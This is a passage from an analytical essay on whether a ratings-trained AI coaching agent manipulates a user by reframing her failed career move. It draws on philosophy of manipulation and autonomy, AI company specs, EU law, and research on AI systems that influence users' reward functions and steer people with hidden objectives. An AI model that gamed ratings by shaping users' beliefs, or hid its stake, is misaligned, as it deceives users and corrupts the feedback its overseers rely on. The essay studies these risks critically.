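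The evidence for a warning about memory is modest, because the shifts in remembered happiness faded within a month and were weaker in the second experiment. There is a better case for mentioning that the client's opinions of other people may change, because a client's relationship with their mother will probably outlast the therapy, and the mother has no say in what happens there. The therapist would need only one sentence at the start, and can repeat it when the conversation turns to her.

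Courts have decided similar questions about medical treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk to which a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance. In *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), a Californian court held that doctors must also disclose personal interests that may affect their medical judgement. John Moore had agreed to have his spleen removed as part of his treatment for leukaemia, but his doctor had not told him of a research and financial interest in Moore's cells.

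Neither ruling applies to coaching software, but together they suggest what Ruth should have heard. She had agreed to coaching, as Moore had agreed to surgery, and in both cases the missing information was what the helper stood to gain. A notice with the right level of detail might read:

> I may talk with you about how your past decisions turned out, including ones I advised you on. These conversations can change how you see and remember those decisions. The firm uses your later ratings to train me, so my training favours whatever makes you judge my advice more kindly.

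The firm should show this before anything has gone wrong, because someone who has just lost a job will struggle to think about training data. It should also give a short reminder at the start of any conversation about the agent's own advice. Ruth also needs to be able to refuse and still get the coaching, for example by keeping her ratings out of training. Otherwise, she might tick the box only because she needs help with her job search.

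### One remark under three accounts of manipulation

Influencing someone without their consent is not automatically manipulative. Friends console each other all the time without asking. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues show in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), and the disagreement matters most for remarks that look harmless. For example, one of the agent's four consolations was that Ruth had negotiated a contract for the first time. The remark was true, she was glad to hear it, and it probably raised her rating.

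Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally steering someone's decisions through hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how they decide. Ruth could see the remark, but she did not know that training had favoured remarks of this kind for their effect on ratings. She was also upset and eager for good news, which could count as the weakness. The definition fits less well on intention, because the agent may not have planned to influence her rating. If the agent had told her about its stake and she had understood, the influence would not have been hidden.

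Robert Noggle, who has surveyed the philosophical literature, describes two other common ways to understand manipulation, as trickery and as pressure. Trickery puts someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a tendency to give something too much weight. Ruth's belief about the contract is true, so the remark would be trickery only if it led her to give the contract too much weight in her verdict. Pressure makes holding out uncomfortable or disadvantageous but still leaves the person a real choice. A single kind remark hardly does that, though an agent that returned to the subject every time Ruth mentioned her evenings would come closer to pressuring her.

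Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that influence can be manipulative without being hidden. On his view, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a means without caring whether it reveals to that person the reasons for doing so. An honest adviser mentions the contract because it gives Ruth a reason to think better of the move, while a careless one mentions it because it will change her view, without caring whether it gives her a reason to.

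| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | The contract remark as Ruth heard it | If Ruth had known about the agent's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | It is intentional and hidden, and exploits a weakness | Its purpose was hidden, but intention is doubtful | No longer manipulation |
| Trickery | It produces a faulty state of mind | Only if she gives the contract too much weight | The same |
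| Pressure | It makes holding out costly | No | No |
| Klenk | The influencer doesn't care whether it reveals reasons | Yes, if only ratings selected the remark | Still yes |

An agent that training selects only for high ratings fits Klenk's account closely. Let m be a remark the agent could make and r the rating that follows. Training pushes the agent towards

m* = argmax E(r | m)

which is the remark with the highest expected rating. Nothing in this expression represents whether m shows Ruth a reason. If a remark that reveals a reason also earns the highest rating, the agent will make it, but only by coincidence. When an empty remark would earn slightly more, the agent will make that one instead. This holds even if the firm publishes every detail of the training and nobody involved wants to mislead anyone.

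Klenk's definition does require the influencer to aim at some effect, and it is debatable whether a trained model aims at anything. One answer is to attribute the aim to the firm, which wanted good ratings and chose a reward that did not depend on how the agent got them. The philosopher Marcia Baron reached a similar position about people. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a manipulator need not be aware of intending to manipulate, because it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means.

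The account may be too broad. A friend who tells Ruth "you did your best" out of habit has not checked whether the remark reveals a reason either, and few people would call that manipulation. Carelessness becomes a serious charge when the careless party also stands to gain and has a great deal of influence, so the agent's gain still matters.

Developers also rarely train on ratings alone. If they reward accuracy and relevance as well, the agent may be sensitive to reasons to some degree, and an auditor can measure how much. The auditor would replay Ruth's history, changing only the outcome of her contract negotiation so that the company rejected everything she asked for. She would still have negotiated for the first time, but that would be a much weaker reason to value the move. If the agent offers the remark just as often and with the same warmth, it is probably not responding to the reason.

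### Four axes, and how to observe them

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They examine how measurable each one is, but do not propose a single definition.

Incentives are the easiest to establish. A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases its reward during training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions through the things they affect to its reward. For Ruth's agent, one path runs from its remarks to her view of the move, then to her rating and the reward. Any such path means that the agent has an incentive to influence the things along it, although it may never act on that incentive. The diagram also suggests that developers could train the system on a deliberately incorrect model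 of the world, in which its words have no effect on a chosen part of the user's mind, so that training does not reward it for changing that part.

Intent is much harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind like ours. One definition they describe, by Hal Ashton, requires that the system has other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Ruth's agent could have said other things, and it gains from a higher rating. It is difficult to tell from outside whether it foresees her rating, because a language model's representation of the world is hidden in its internal calculations. An auditor can instead change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts. If praise for the contract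 stopped raising ratings and a retrained agent switched to another consolation that did, it would look more like a system that steers towards the rating than one that just tends to praise contracts.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. An auditor can read what the firm disclosed, but it is harder to find out what Ruth understood. She may be mistaken about how the agent works, and if the auditor asks "Did you notice it trying to change your mind?", she may say yes because the question suggests it. Carroll and colleagues also see no general answer to how much someone has to know. Ruth knew that she was talking to an AI system and that it was trying to help her, but she also needed to know how the firm had trained it, and she did not.

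People's satisfaction with advice does not show whether the adviser hid its objective from them. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which tested advisers with a hidden objective, also covered emotional problems such as a fight with a close friend. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the worse options for these problems included avoidance and self-blame, and the misaligned advisers shifted people's preferences towards them by up to 20 percentage points. Even so, 86.5% of people called one of the two misaligned advisers helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral adviser (87.2%). The share for the other, which also used established influence techniques, was not much lower, at 75.6%.

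Expertise may not help people notice either. In an Anthropic study reported in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026), experts helped by an agent followed its hidden leaning 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Lasser points out that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. Ruth cares a great deal about her career, so the figure may not apply to her, though she also wants to believe a kinder view of the past.

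Harm depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Ruth's earlier self is a poor baseline, because people change without being manipulated, often for the better. Some researchers instead try to estimate how a person's views would have shifted without the system, for example by looking at similar users who never discussed a failed move with it. Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to make a value judgement about whether the kinder view is worse for Ruth.

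Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their account, a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. This makes coercion too broad. Carroll and colleagues themselves cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option. If Ruth noticed what the agent was doing and disliked it, she could close the app, and an unwelcome influence that is so easy to escape is closer to nagging.

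The first half also needs care, because Ruth can assent only to what she knows about. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a friend off a plane by describing real crashes. The friend might happily agree to hear about recent accidents without realising that the speaker chose those stories to keep the friend at home. When Ruth welcomes the contract remark, her assent is limited in the same way.

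### Does openness spoil the effect?

One objection to disclosure is that it might stop reframing from helping. If reframing worked only on people who did not notice it, a firm would have to choose between helping Ruth and being honest with her.

Most of the evidence for reappraisal comes from people who knew they were using it, because researchers had taught them the technique or told them to use it. Cognitive therapy also trains patients to use it without the therapist. People who know the purpose may exaggerate the benefit to please the researchers, so the true effect could be smaller than reported. But reappraisal seems very unlikely to depend on secrecy.

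Even placebos can have an effect without deception. For *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave placebo pills to patients with irritable bowel syndrome and told them what the pills were. After three weeks, 59% of these patients reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who received no pills. The study had only 80 patients. They all knew which group they were in, so part of the difference may reflect what they expected to report.

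A person may know what method an adviser is using without knowing what the adviser stands to gain. Ruth may be happy to practise seeing the move differently, yet discount what the agent says once she learns that it gains from her conclusion. If she does, no legitimate effect is lost, because a consolation that persuades her only while she is unaware of the agent's stake relies on credit she would not knowingly have given it.

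An auditor can separate the two with an experiment. Volunteers whose own job moves went badly would discuss them with the agent under different notices. Some would learn only about the method, and others about the method and the agent's stake. For comparison, a further set of volunteers would receive a fair account under each notice. With v for the average rating of the original advice, the part of the rating that depends on not knowing about the stake is

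H = (v_agent, method − v_agent, stake) − (v_fair, method − v_fair, stake)

Suppose that learning about the stake lowers the rating from 4.1 to 2.9 stars after the agent's usual conversation, and from 3.1 to 2.8 after the fair account. H is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 stars. We subtract the drop for the fair account because some people will distrust anything an adviser with a stake tells them, even if it is true.

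A low value of H would be much less informative, because people often make too little allowance for a conflict of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the estimators corrected for too little of it, so disclosure left the estimators worse off.

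Notices about AI could go wrong in a similar way. Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reports growing evidence that labelling a system as AI can deepen people's trust in it, and cites an earlier study in which some users still took a chatbot for a human after being told what it was. Ruth's notice would tell her more than such a label does, but she might still take it as a sign that the firm is unusually honest and become less wary. The firm should therefore check what users understood, for instance by asking them a week later what the agent gains from a good rating, and should not treat the notice as permission for one-sided conversations.

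### What company rules cover

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes closest to the contract remark. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not try to create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis. Under the document's rule of thumb, Claude may be manipulating someone if it would not be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset on finding out.

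One of its examples involves a retrospective appraisal, in which a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not simply tell them that nothing could have been done. It may point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Claude may therefore offer a compassionate reframing as long as it does not deceive the person.

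The contract remark would pass on its own, since it is true and kind. Leaving out the complaints through several conversations would not pass if the agent was trying to give Ruth a false impression, but a habit acquired in training need not involve any such attempt. The rule of thumb covers more, because Ruth might well be upset to learn that the agent's reward depended on her verdict. However, an agent can apply it only if it knows about that dependence. The constitution guides how Anthropic trains and assesses Claude, but it does not give Ruth a right to be told.

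OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits manipulation in broader terms. Under its red lines, OpenAI would not allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company revised the document in October 2026 but left the red lines unchanged. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. An agent discussing its own failed advice will often be in such a situation.

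According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is failing to use its abilities where people most need them. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and help them reflect without deciding for them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By this standard, the agent should have told Ruth about the complaints, because they are relevant to her verdict and to her next choice. The contract remark would be fine as part of a fuller conversation.

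The other part is disclosure. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new rules for memory and context, explains that a model must answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context. It should also distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred. Ruth would have to know to ask, though. If she asked why the agent had brought up the contract, it would have to say that it remembered her pride in negotiating it. But even a full answer about memory might leave out the stake, because the way a firm uses ratings in training is not context in a conversation.

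Ruth's agent comes from a separate firm, which limits the protection further. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises people transparency about the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour in its own consumer products. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it. As KIberblick notes, OpenAI also acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully reflect the document.

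### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act does bind firms, but its threshold for banning manipulation is high. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

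Ruth's agent could fall under Article 5 even without intent, because the article applies if distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody designed, for example by gaming human feedback in training. They also associate lawful persuasion with transparency and respect for autonomy, and an undisclosed stake would weaken both.

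The requirement of harm is a greater obstacle. Ruth's extra stars did her almost no harm, and she lost her secure job because of the original advice, before the reframing began. A regulator would have to show that the kinder verdict led her to rely on the agent again and that this caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm, which would be very difficult for a remark that was true and welcome. The Act's preamble also says that the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment, and lists explicit consent among the standards for such treatment. The firm could not rely on this, because a career coach is not treating a mental illness, but it shows that lawmakers saw consent as part of what makes deliberate psychological influence acceptable.

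Krook thinks the Act is unlikely to prevent the harm that can build up through long conversations with a therapeutic chatbot. The Act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but each exchange may look insignificant, and the harm can occur even when the user knows they are talking to an AI system. Similarly, a dozen small consolations could leave Ruth trusting a careless adviser, even though an inspector who examined any one of them would find nothing wrong.

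Krook also considers data protection law, which may be more useful to Ruth because it concerns what the firm told her about her ratings. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, firms must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes. In 2013, under the previous law, Europe's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. The box that Ruth ticked is no more specific. She could complain about it without proving manipulation or significant harm, but the firm might only have to reword the box, and the agent could go on talking to her in the same way.

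## Would the person endorse the change on reflection?

Rewording the box would not change what Ruth already believes, but the firm could still tell her how she came to believe it. Suppose it explains the agent's stake, and after thinking it over for a week she says she is glad of her new view and means to keep it. Many people would accept her answer as final, since she is judging her own past. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common distinction that supports this view. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs, while manipulation pursues a goal without their full awareness.

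Ruth's approval is hard to interpret because a successful reframing also changes the standards she judges by. If the agent has persuaded her to judge a job by what it teaches her, she will probably use that standard to judge whether the agent helped her. She could ask a deeper question, such as whether she wants to be someone who puts experience before predictable hours. Philosophers call such a want a higher-order desire, because it is a desire about her other desires. But Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, points out that manipulation can produce higher-order desires too.

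### A model in which the judge can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman called Alice who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, which is easier to do by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her about her diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a way of eating that might have horrified her at the start.

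Developers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. The agent is in some situation s and takes an action a, the situation changes to s′, and a fixed function R scores the step. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions R_θ, one for each state of mind θ that the person could be in. Like z in the equation for Ruth's rating, θ covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change θ as well as the situation, with probability

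P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Ruth may judge the same remark differently on the day she lost her job than she does a month later, so the same step can now have several scores, and somebody has to choose which one counts.

The simplest example in the paper has two states of mind. At each step, an agent either shows a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or does nothing, which leaves him as his usual self or returns him to it. He scores the agent's actions as follows:

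| Bob's state of mind | Agent shows conspiracy theories | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Usual self | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose that Bob's current view at each moment decides the score for that step. An agent that influences him at every step loses 100 points at first, because his usual self is still the judge, and gains 100 at each step after that. Over n steps, the totals are

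influence: −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

no influence: 10n

After two steps, influencing Bob has earned 0 points and doing nothing has earned 20. After three, influencing him has earned 100 and doing nothing has earned 30. An agent that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he objected beforehand. Recommender systems that learn from clicks optimize roughly this objective, since each click records what the user likes at that moment.

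Carroll and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond these particular numbers, in simple cases where the influence is irreversible. If the average score per step is eventually higher after the influence than the agent could achieve without it, influence becomes the best policy once the agent plans far enough ahead. The person's initial objection affects only how far ahead the agent must plan for this to happen.

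An agent can even gain from influence that the person dislikes both before and after it changes them. In another example, a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 before the change, and 25 and 20 after it. They prefer inaction in both cases, but the change makes them score everything higher. Over two steps, influence followed by inaction earns 0 + 25 = 25 points, while inaction throughout earns 10. Similarly, an agent that kept Ruth in a sunny mood could get better ratings for everything it did, including things she would rather it had not done.

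### Scoring everything by the final view

In Bob's case, scoring each step by his current view at least counts his first objection. The final-reward objective ignores it. If θ_H is the person's state of mind after the last of H steps, the total is

R_θH(step 1) + R_θH(step 2) + … + R_θH(step H)

so the person at the end judges everything, including what the agent did before they had changed. The believer gives 100 points to the very step that Bob's usual self scored at −100, and influence pays from the first step.

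| Number of steps | No influence | Influence, with Bob's view at each step as judge | Influence, with Bob's final view as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues call this a "carte blanche" for influence. Planning less far ahead would have protected Bob under the previous rule, but it makes no difference under this one.

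People often learn over time, which is still a good reason to trust their later judgements. In the paper's clickbait example, a reader at first prefers sensational headlines, then becomes disillusioned and ends up preferring ordinary news. Hindsight simulation also relies on this kind of learning. The final view is reliable when it changed mainly because the person gained information, but unreliable when the agent caused much of the change.

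A firm can adopt this objective without naming it. If users rate a conversation when it ends, and the firm trains the agent to maximise that rating over the whole conversation, the result is close to a final-reward objective. In Ruth's case, the period covers several conversations. She may have bristled when the agent first told her that nobody could have foreseen the trouble, but the firm never learned of that reaction. By the time she gave her rating, hearing it several times had changed her.

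### Four judges for a client who wants to change

If the final view is so easy to influence, developers might look for a judge whom the agent can't corrupt. Therapy is a hard case for any rule that picks such a judge, because its purpose is to change the client's outlook. One of the paper's examples is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. He might, for example, treat every mistake at work as proof that he is incompetent, and want to stop.

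| Who judges | What the agent does to Bob | The cost for Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| His earlier self | Leaves him alone | The chatbot supports the outlook he came to change |
| His later self | Converts him | Any outlook will do if he ends up content with it |
| The self he would have become without the agent | Leaves him alone | The chatbot can't aim for more insight than he would have reached unaided |
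| Every self he could become, by agreement | Leaves him alone | A single dissenting self can block the treatment |

A chatbot judged by Charlie's earlier preferences would have a reason to talk him back into his harsh view of himself if he began to doubt it, even though it would gain nothing by changing the standard it is judged by. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Charlie for his preferences again every few months may not help, since the chatbot could have kept them from changing.

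Following a person's earlier preferences can also lead them into a life they will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that follows his earlier preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores each step at −10, because it counts only his original ambition.

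The third judge is the self Charlie would have become without the chatbot. This standard allows for growth and excludes the chatbot's effect on his opinions. But if Charlie would not have changed on his own, the judge would still be the man who thinks every mistake proves him incompetent, so even a perfect estimate of how he would have developed would be of little use. The would-be poet has the same problem as before, because without the agent he would have kept his ambition.

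Carroll and colleagues propose the fourth rule themselves and call it unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that state of mind θ expects from an agent's way of behaving, π. The agent may behave in that way only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

Among the options that pass, the agent should avoid any one if another is better for some of the person's selves and no worse for the others. This rule permits some influence. Taylor, for instance, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst, so the agent may encourage either career.

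Such agreement may be rare. If Charlie's self-critical side rates the chatbot's challenges even slightly worse than silence, the chatbot has to stay silent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction. They suggest judging a course of events from the person's final state of mind, but with added limits. An agent should not shift someone's preferences too far or too fast relative to a chosen baseline, or worsen factual errors behind those preferences.

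In Ruth's case, the limit on factual errors would rule out the claim about foresight even if she endorsed it. A limit on how far preferences may move is harder to set, because a client may want a large change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or violence. For education, they suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison. For Ruth, the comparison could be a coach with no stake in the rating.

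None of the four judges gives enough weight to Charlie's request for help. He may dislike each challenge and still want the change they bring about. The model can represent this wish only indirectly, because it scores actions and events, not changes from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could score those changes. Without such scores, they find that all eight rules they compare either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

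### The same numbers, a welcome influence

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is too tired to want it.

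Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the agent's actions change her state of mind in the same way. Many people would still say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other agent should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general formula based on these scores can give both answers, because the input is the same in both cases. They add that the answer for Diana is open to dispute, since she may have every right to an undisturbed evening.

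One reply is that the model leaves out too much. If it recorded that Diana had hired a trainer while Bob had asked for nothing, the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on missing detail, but doubt that developers could ever capture everything relevant in the scores.

Changing the scores doesn't solve the problem either. Bob's usual self could protect himself by scoring conversion at −10,000, but the believer could respond with 100,000, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding scores from different states of mind makes sense only if they share a scale, and the model doesn't guarantee that they do.

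An auditor who had Ruth's ratings from every week of the past year would face the same limit. The ratings might look the same whether a good coach had helped her stop blaming herself or an agent had talked her out of a complaint. The two cases differ in how the agent changed her view.

### How the change came about

Nora Ammann takes this route in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on how AI systems may alter what people value. Ammann compares people who all come to love jazz:

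- **Daniel** falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and gradually comes to appreciate the music.
- **Elsa** joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it.
- **Finley** has no particular feelings about jazz until a recommender system serves up video after video about it, and becomes obsessed within a few weeks.

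Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up loving jazz, so that outcome can't be what makes Elsa's case objectionable. Ammann looks at how far each person directed the process and could slow it, stop it or change its course. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley's case falls in between, since nobody forced them to watch the videos but the platform may have exploited habits that are hard to resist. Ammann offers this criterion as a starting point and accepts that some cases will remain unclear.

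Ruth's case resembles Finley's. Unlike Elsa, she could close the app whenever she liked, but she could hardly correct the course of a change without knowing that the agent's training had favoured it. She also hadn't set out to care less about predictable hours, whereas Daniel had set out to understand jazz.

The ability to stop can't be an absolute requirement for a change to be legitimate. Someone with an addiction may enter a clinic because it is hard to leave, and few people would call their recovery illegitimate. They directed the process by choosing a place that would hold them to treatment, so agreement beforehand still matters when a person can't easily stop.

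The philosopher John Christman makes the history of a desire part of what it means to be autonomous, or self-governing. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version with three conditions, which in plainer words are:

1. The person did not resist the way the desire developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
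3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Mele notes that the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed, so someone could acquire a desire sensibly yet be quite irrational about it now. In correspondence with Mele, Christman agreed to require minimal rationality in the present as well.

Christman later argued, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, that someone is not autonomous with respect to a trait if knowing how it developed would make them disavow it. Christman's example is a woman who is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because she was kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If remembering this would make her reject the cause, her devotion is not autonomous.

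Christman asks how people regard the trait in light of its history, not simply whether they like the history. Someone may think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the person it made them. Ruth could likewise be furious with the firm and still believe the move taught her something. His standard also requires less than wholehearted approval. Ruth may have mixed feelings about her new view, provided she doesn't feel it is alien to her and want to be rid of it.

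Some philosophers think that origins are the wrong thing to examine. *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* accepts that a person's history with a desire matters, but argues that autonomy depends on whether they have engaged with it in the right way, however they acquired it. On this view, Ruth could adopt an idea from a self-interested agent and make it her own by questioning it and arguing about it with friends. The objection is strong, since people pick up many of their best ideas by accident or from someone with something to sell. But Ruth can't question the idea properly if she lacks the facts that count against it or doesn't know that its source had a stake. Both views therefore support giving her that information and seeing how she responds.

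### When the person wants to become a different judge

Daniel didn't yet value jazz, so it is unclear what reason he had to spend weeks on it. The same puzzle arises in therapy. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the philosopher Agnes Callard calls the reason such a person acts on a proleptic reason. They know that they don't yet fully appreciate something, and they feel a need to do better. Someone learning to appreciate classical music, for example, acts on a value they only partly grasp so far.

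Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes aspiration, in which a person acquires new values through their own work, from two other processes. The first is self-cultivation, in which a person acquires beliefs, habits or skills that serve what they already value. The second is having one's values changed by other people.

If Ruth already wanted to be braver about her career and used the coaching to practise, the change would be self-cultivation. If she had sensed that she cared too much about security and set out to discover what else work could offer, it would be aspiration. But if she came to the agent angry about her lost evenings and left thinking that evenings matter less, without having sought such a change, it would be closer to something the agent did to her.

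When Charlie starts therapy, he can't yet see the world as he hopes to, but he can tell that his present outlook is defective and work to improve it. In doing so, he gives his later self some authority in advance. This is narrower than the final-reward objective, because the authority covers only the change he was working towards, not whatever outlook he ends up with. If Charlie wanted to be less harsh on himself but came to believe that his work did not matter at all, his later contentment would not be what he had asked for.

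### The harm of preventing change

*The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, since people who cannot revise what they care about have lost part of their freedom to shape their own lives. Ammann therefore also considers it a mistake for a cautious firm to bar its agent from ever influencing a user's values.

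No one has to intend this harm. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* describes one mechanism, value collapse, in which an explicit measure of a value gradually replaces the value itself. Students who watch their grades may pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom, which grades capture badly, and may then find it harder to notice what they are missing. An agent can make this worse by pursuing the measure more effectively and in more areas of life.

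Suppose Ruth's firm reacts to criticism by locking in the priorities she stated at sign-up. The agent now filters out every job with irregular hours and corrects her whenever she speaks well of the move. If her father's needs change, or if she really did discover that she likes negotiating, the agent will keep steering her back to what she wanted a year ago. It might protect her from manipulation while denying her the kind of help good coaches give. A test of endorsement therefore has to let her say that she has changed her mind and is glad of it.

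### Asking again with the facts on the table

Christman's question is hypothetical, but an auditor can put a version of it to Ruth. This informed re-rating would work as follows:

1. **Record her present view.** Ruth rates the original advice and explains in her own words what she now thinks of the move.
2. **Explain how the agent came to offer that view.** The auditor tells her that training favoured remarks that raised ratings, and lists the consolations the agent offered. The auditor does not call them manipulative, since that would give her the answer.
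3. **Show her the strongest rival account.** Someone with no stake in her rating writes the best truthful case against the agent's version. It covers the complaints about the company's hours and quotes her first message about needing to look after her father. She sees the agent's version beside it.
4. **Ask again.** After several days without any coaching on the subject, she rates the advice once more, says whether she would keep her view of the move, and answers the account she finds less convincing.

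The rival account matters because the second step alone gives Ruth a reason for doubt but nothing to compare her view with. She might trust the agent a little less and still be unable to think of another way to see the move. Seeing her own earlier words also lets her treat her former view as evidence without being bound by it, and if she disagrees with what she wrote, she has to notice that she does.

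Ruth needs to read both accounts because one-sided true examples could sway her in either direction, as they did Patihis and Herrera's participants. If she read only the case against the agent, the auditor could make her verdict artificially harsh, just as the agent had made it artificially favorable. With many users, the auditor should vary which account comes first.

An extra rating between the second and third steps helps show why a person's view changed. Suppose Ruth starts at 4.5 stars, drops to 4 when she learns about the training, and drops to 2 after she reads the rival account. Most of the fall came after she saw the missing facts, which suggests that her view had depended on not having them. If she had instead dropped to 2 when she learned about the training, before seeing any new facts about the move, that would suggest she had mainly been trusting the agent. However, people may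 stick to a rating they have just given. An auditor with enough users could ask only half of them for the extra rating and check whether the two halves' final ratings differ.

Her explanation tells the auditor more than her stars do:

| Ruth's response | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| She keeps her view and has a good answer to the rival account | The view is probably her own by now |
| She keeps it but can't say why the rival account is wrong | She may be repeating what the agent told her |
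| She resents the firm's method but keeps the view | The view may be hers, though the firm still had no proper consent |
| She revises it in light of the complaints | The agent's account had left out something she needed |
| She rejects it once she learns how the agent came to offer it | The view depended on trust that she now withdraws |

A change of mind at this stage does not prove manipulation. Ruth could reject a fair view because she is angry with the firm, which is one reason to wait several days. Reflection can also mislead people about themselves. Christman mentions Jude, in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who reflects on his love for his cousin and wrongly decides that it is only a relative's concern. Reflection can even damage what it examines. Christman imagines someone announcing at breakfast that they have been reconsidering their commitment to their partner, which may shake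 the relationship even if the commitment ends up stronger.

A view that survives reflection can also be suspect. Christman rules out reflection under influences that guarantee its result, such as intimidation or an education that prevented people from questioning what they learned. A few coaching conversations are a far weaker influence, so Ruth's re-rating should be reasonably informative. A re-rating would be much less informative for someone who had confided in an agent every day for years and learned from it how to weigh evidence about their own life. They would judge the rival account using habits of thought that the agent had helped to form.

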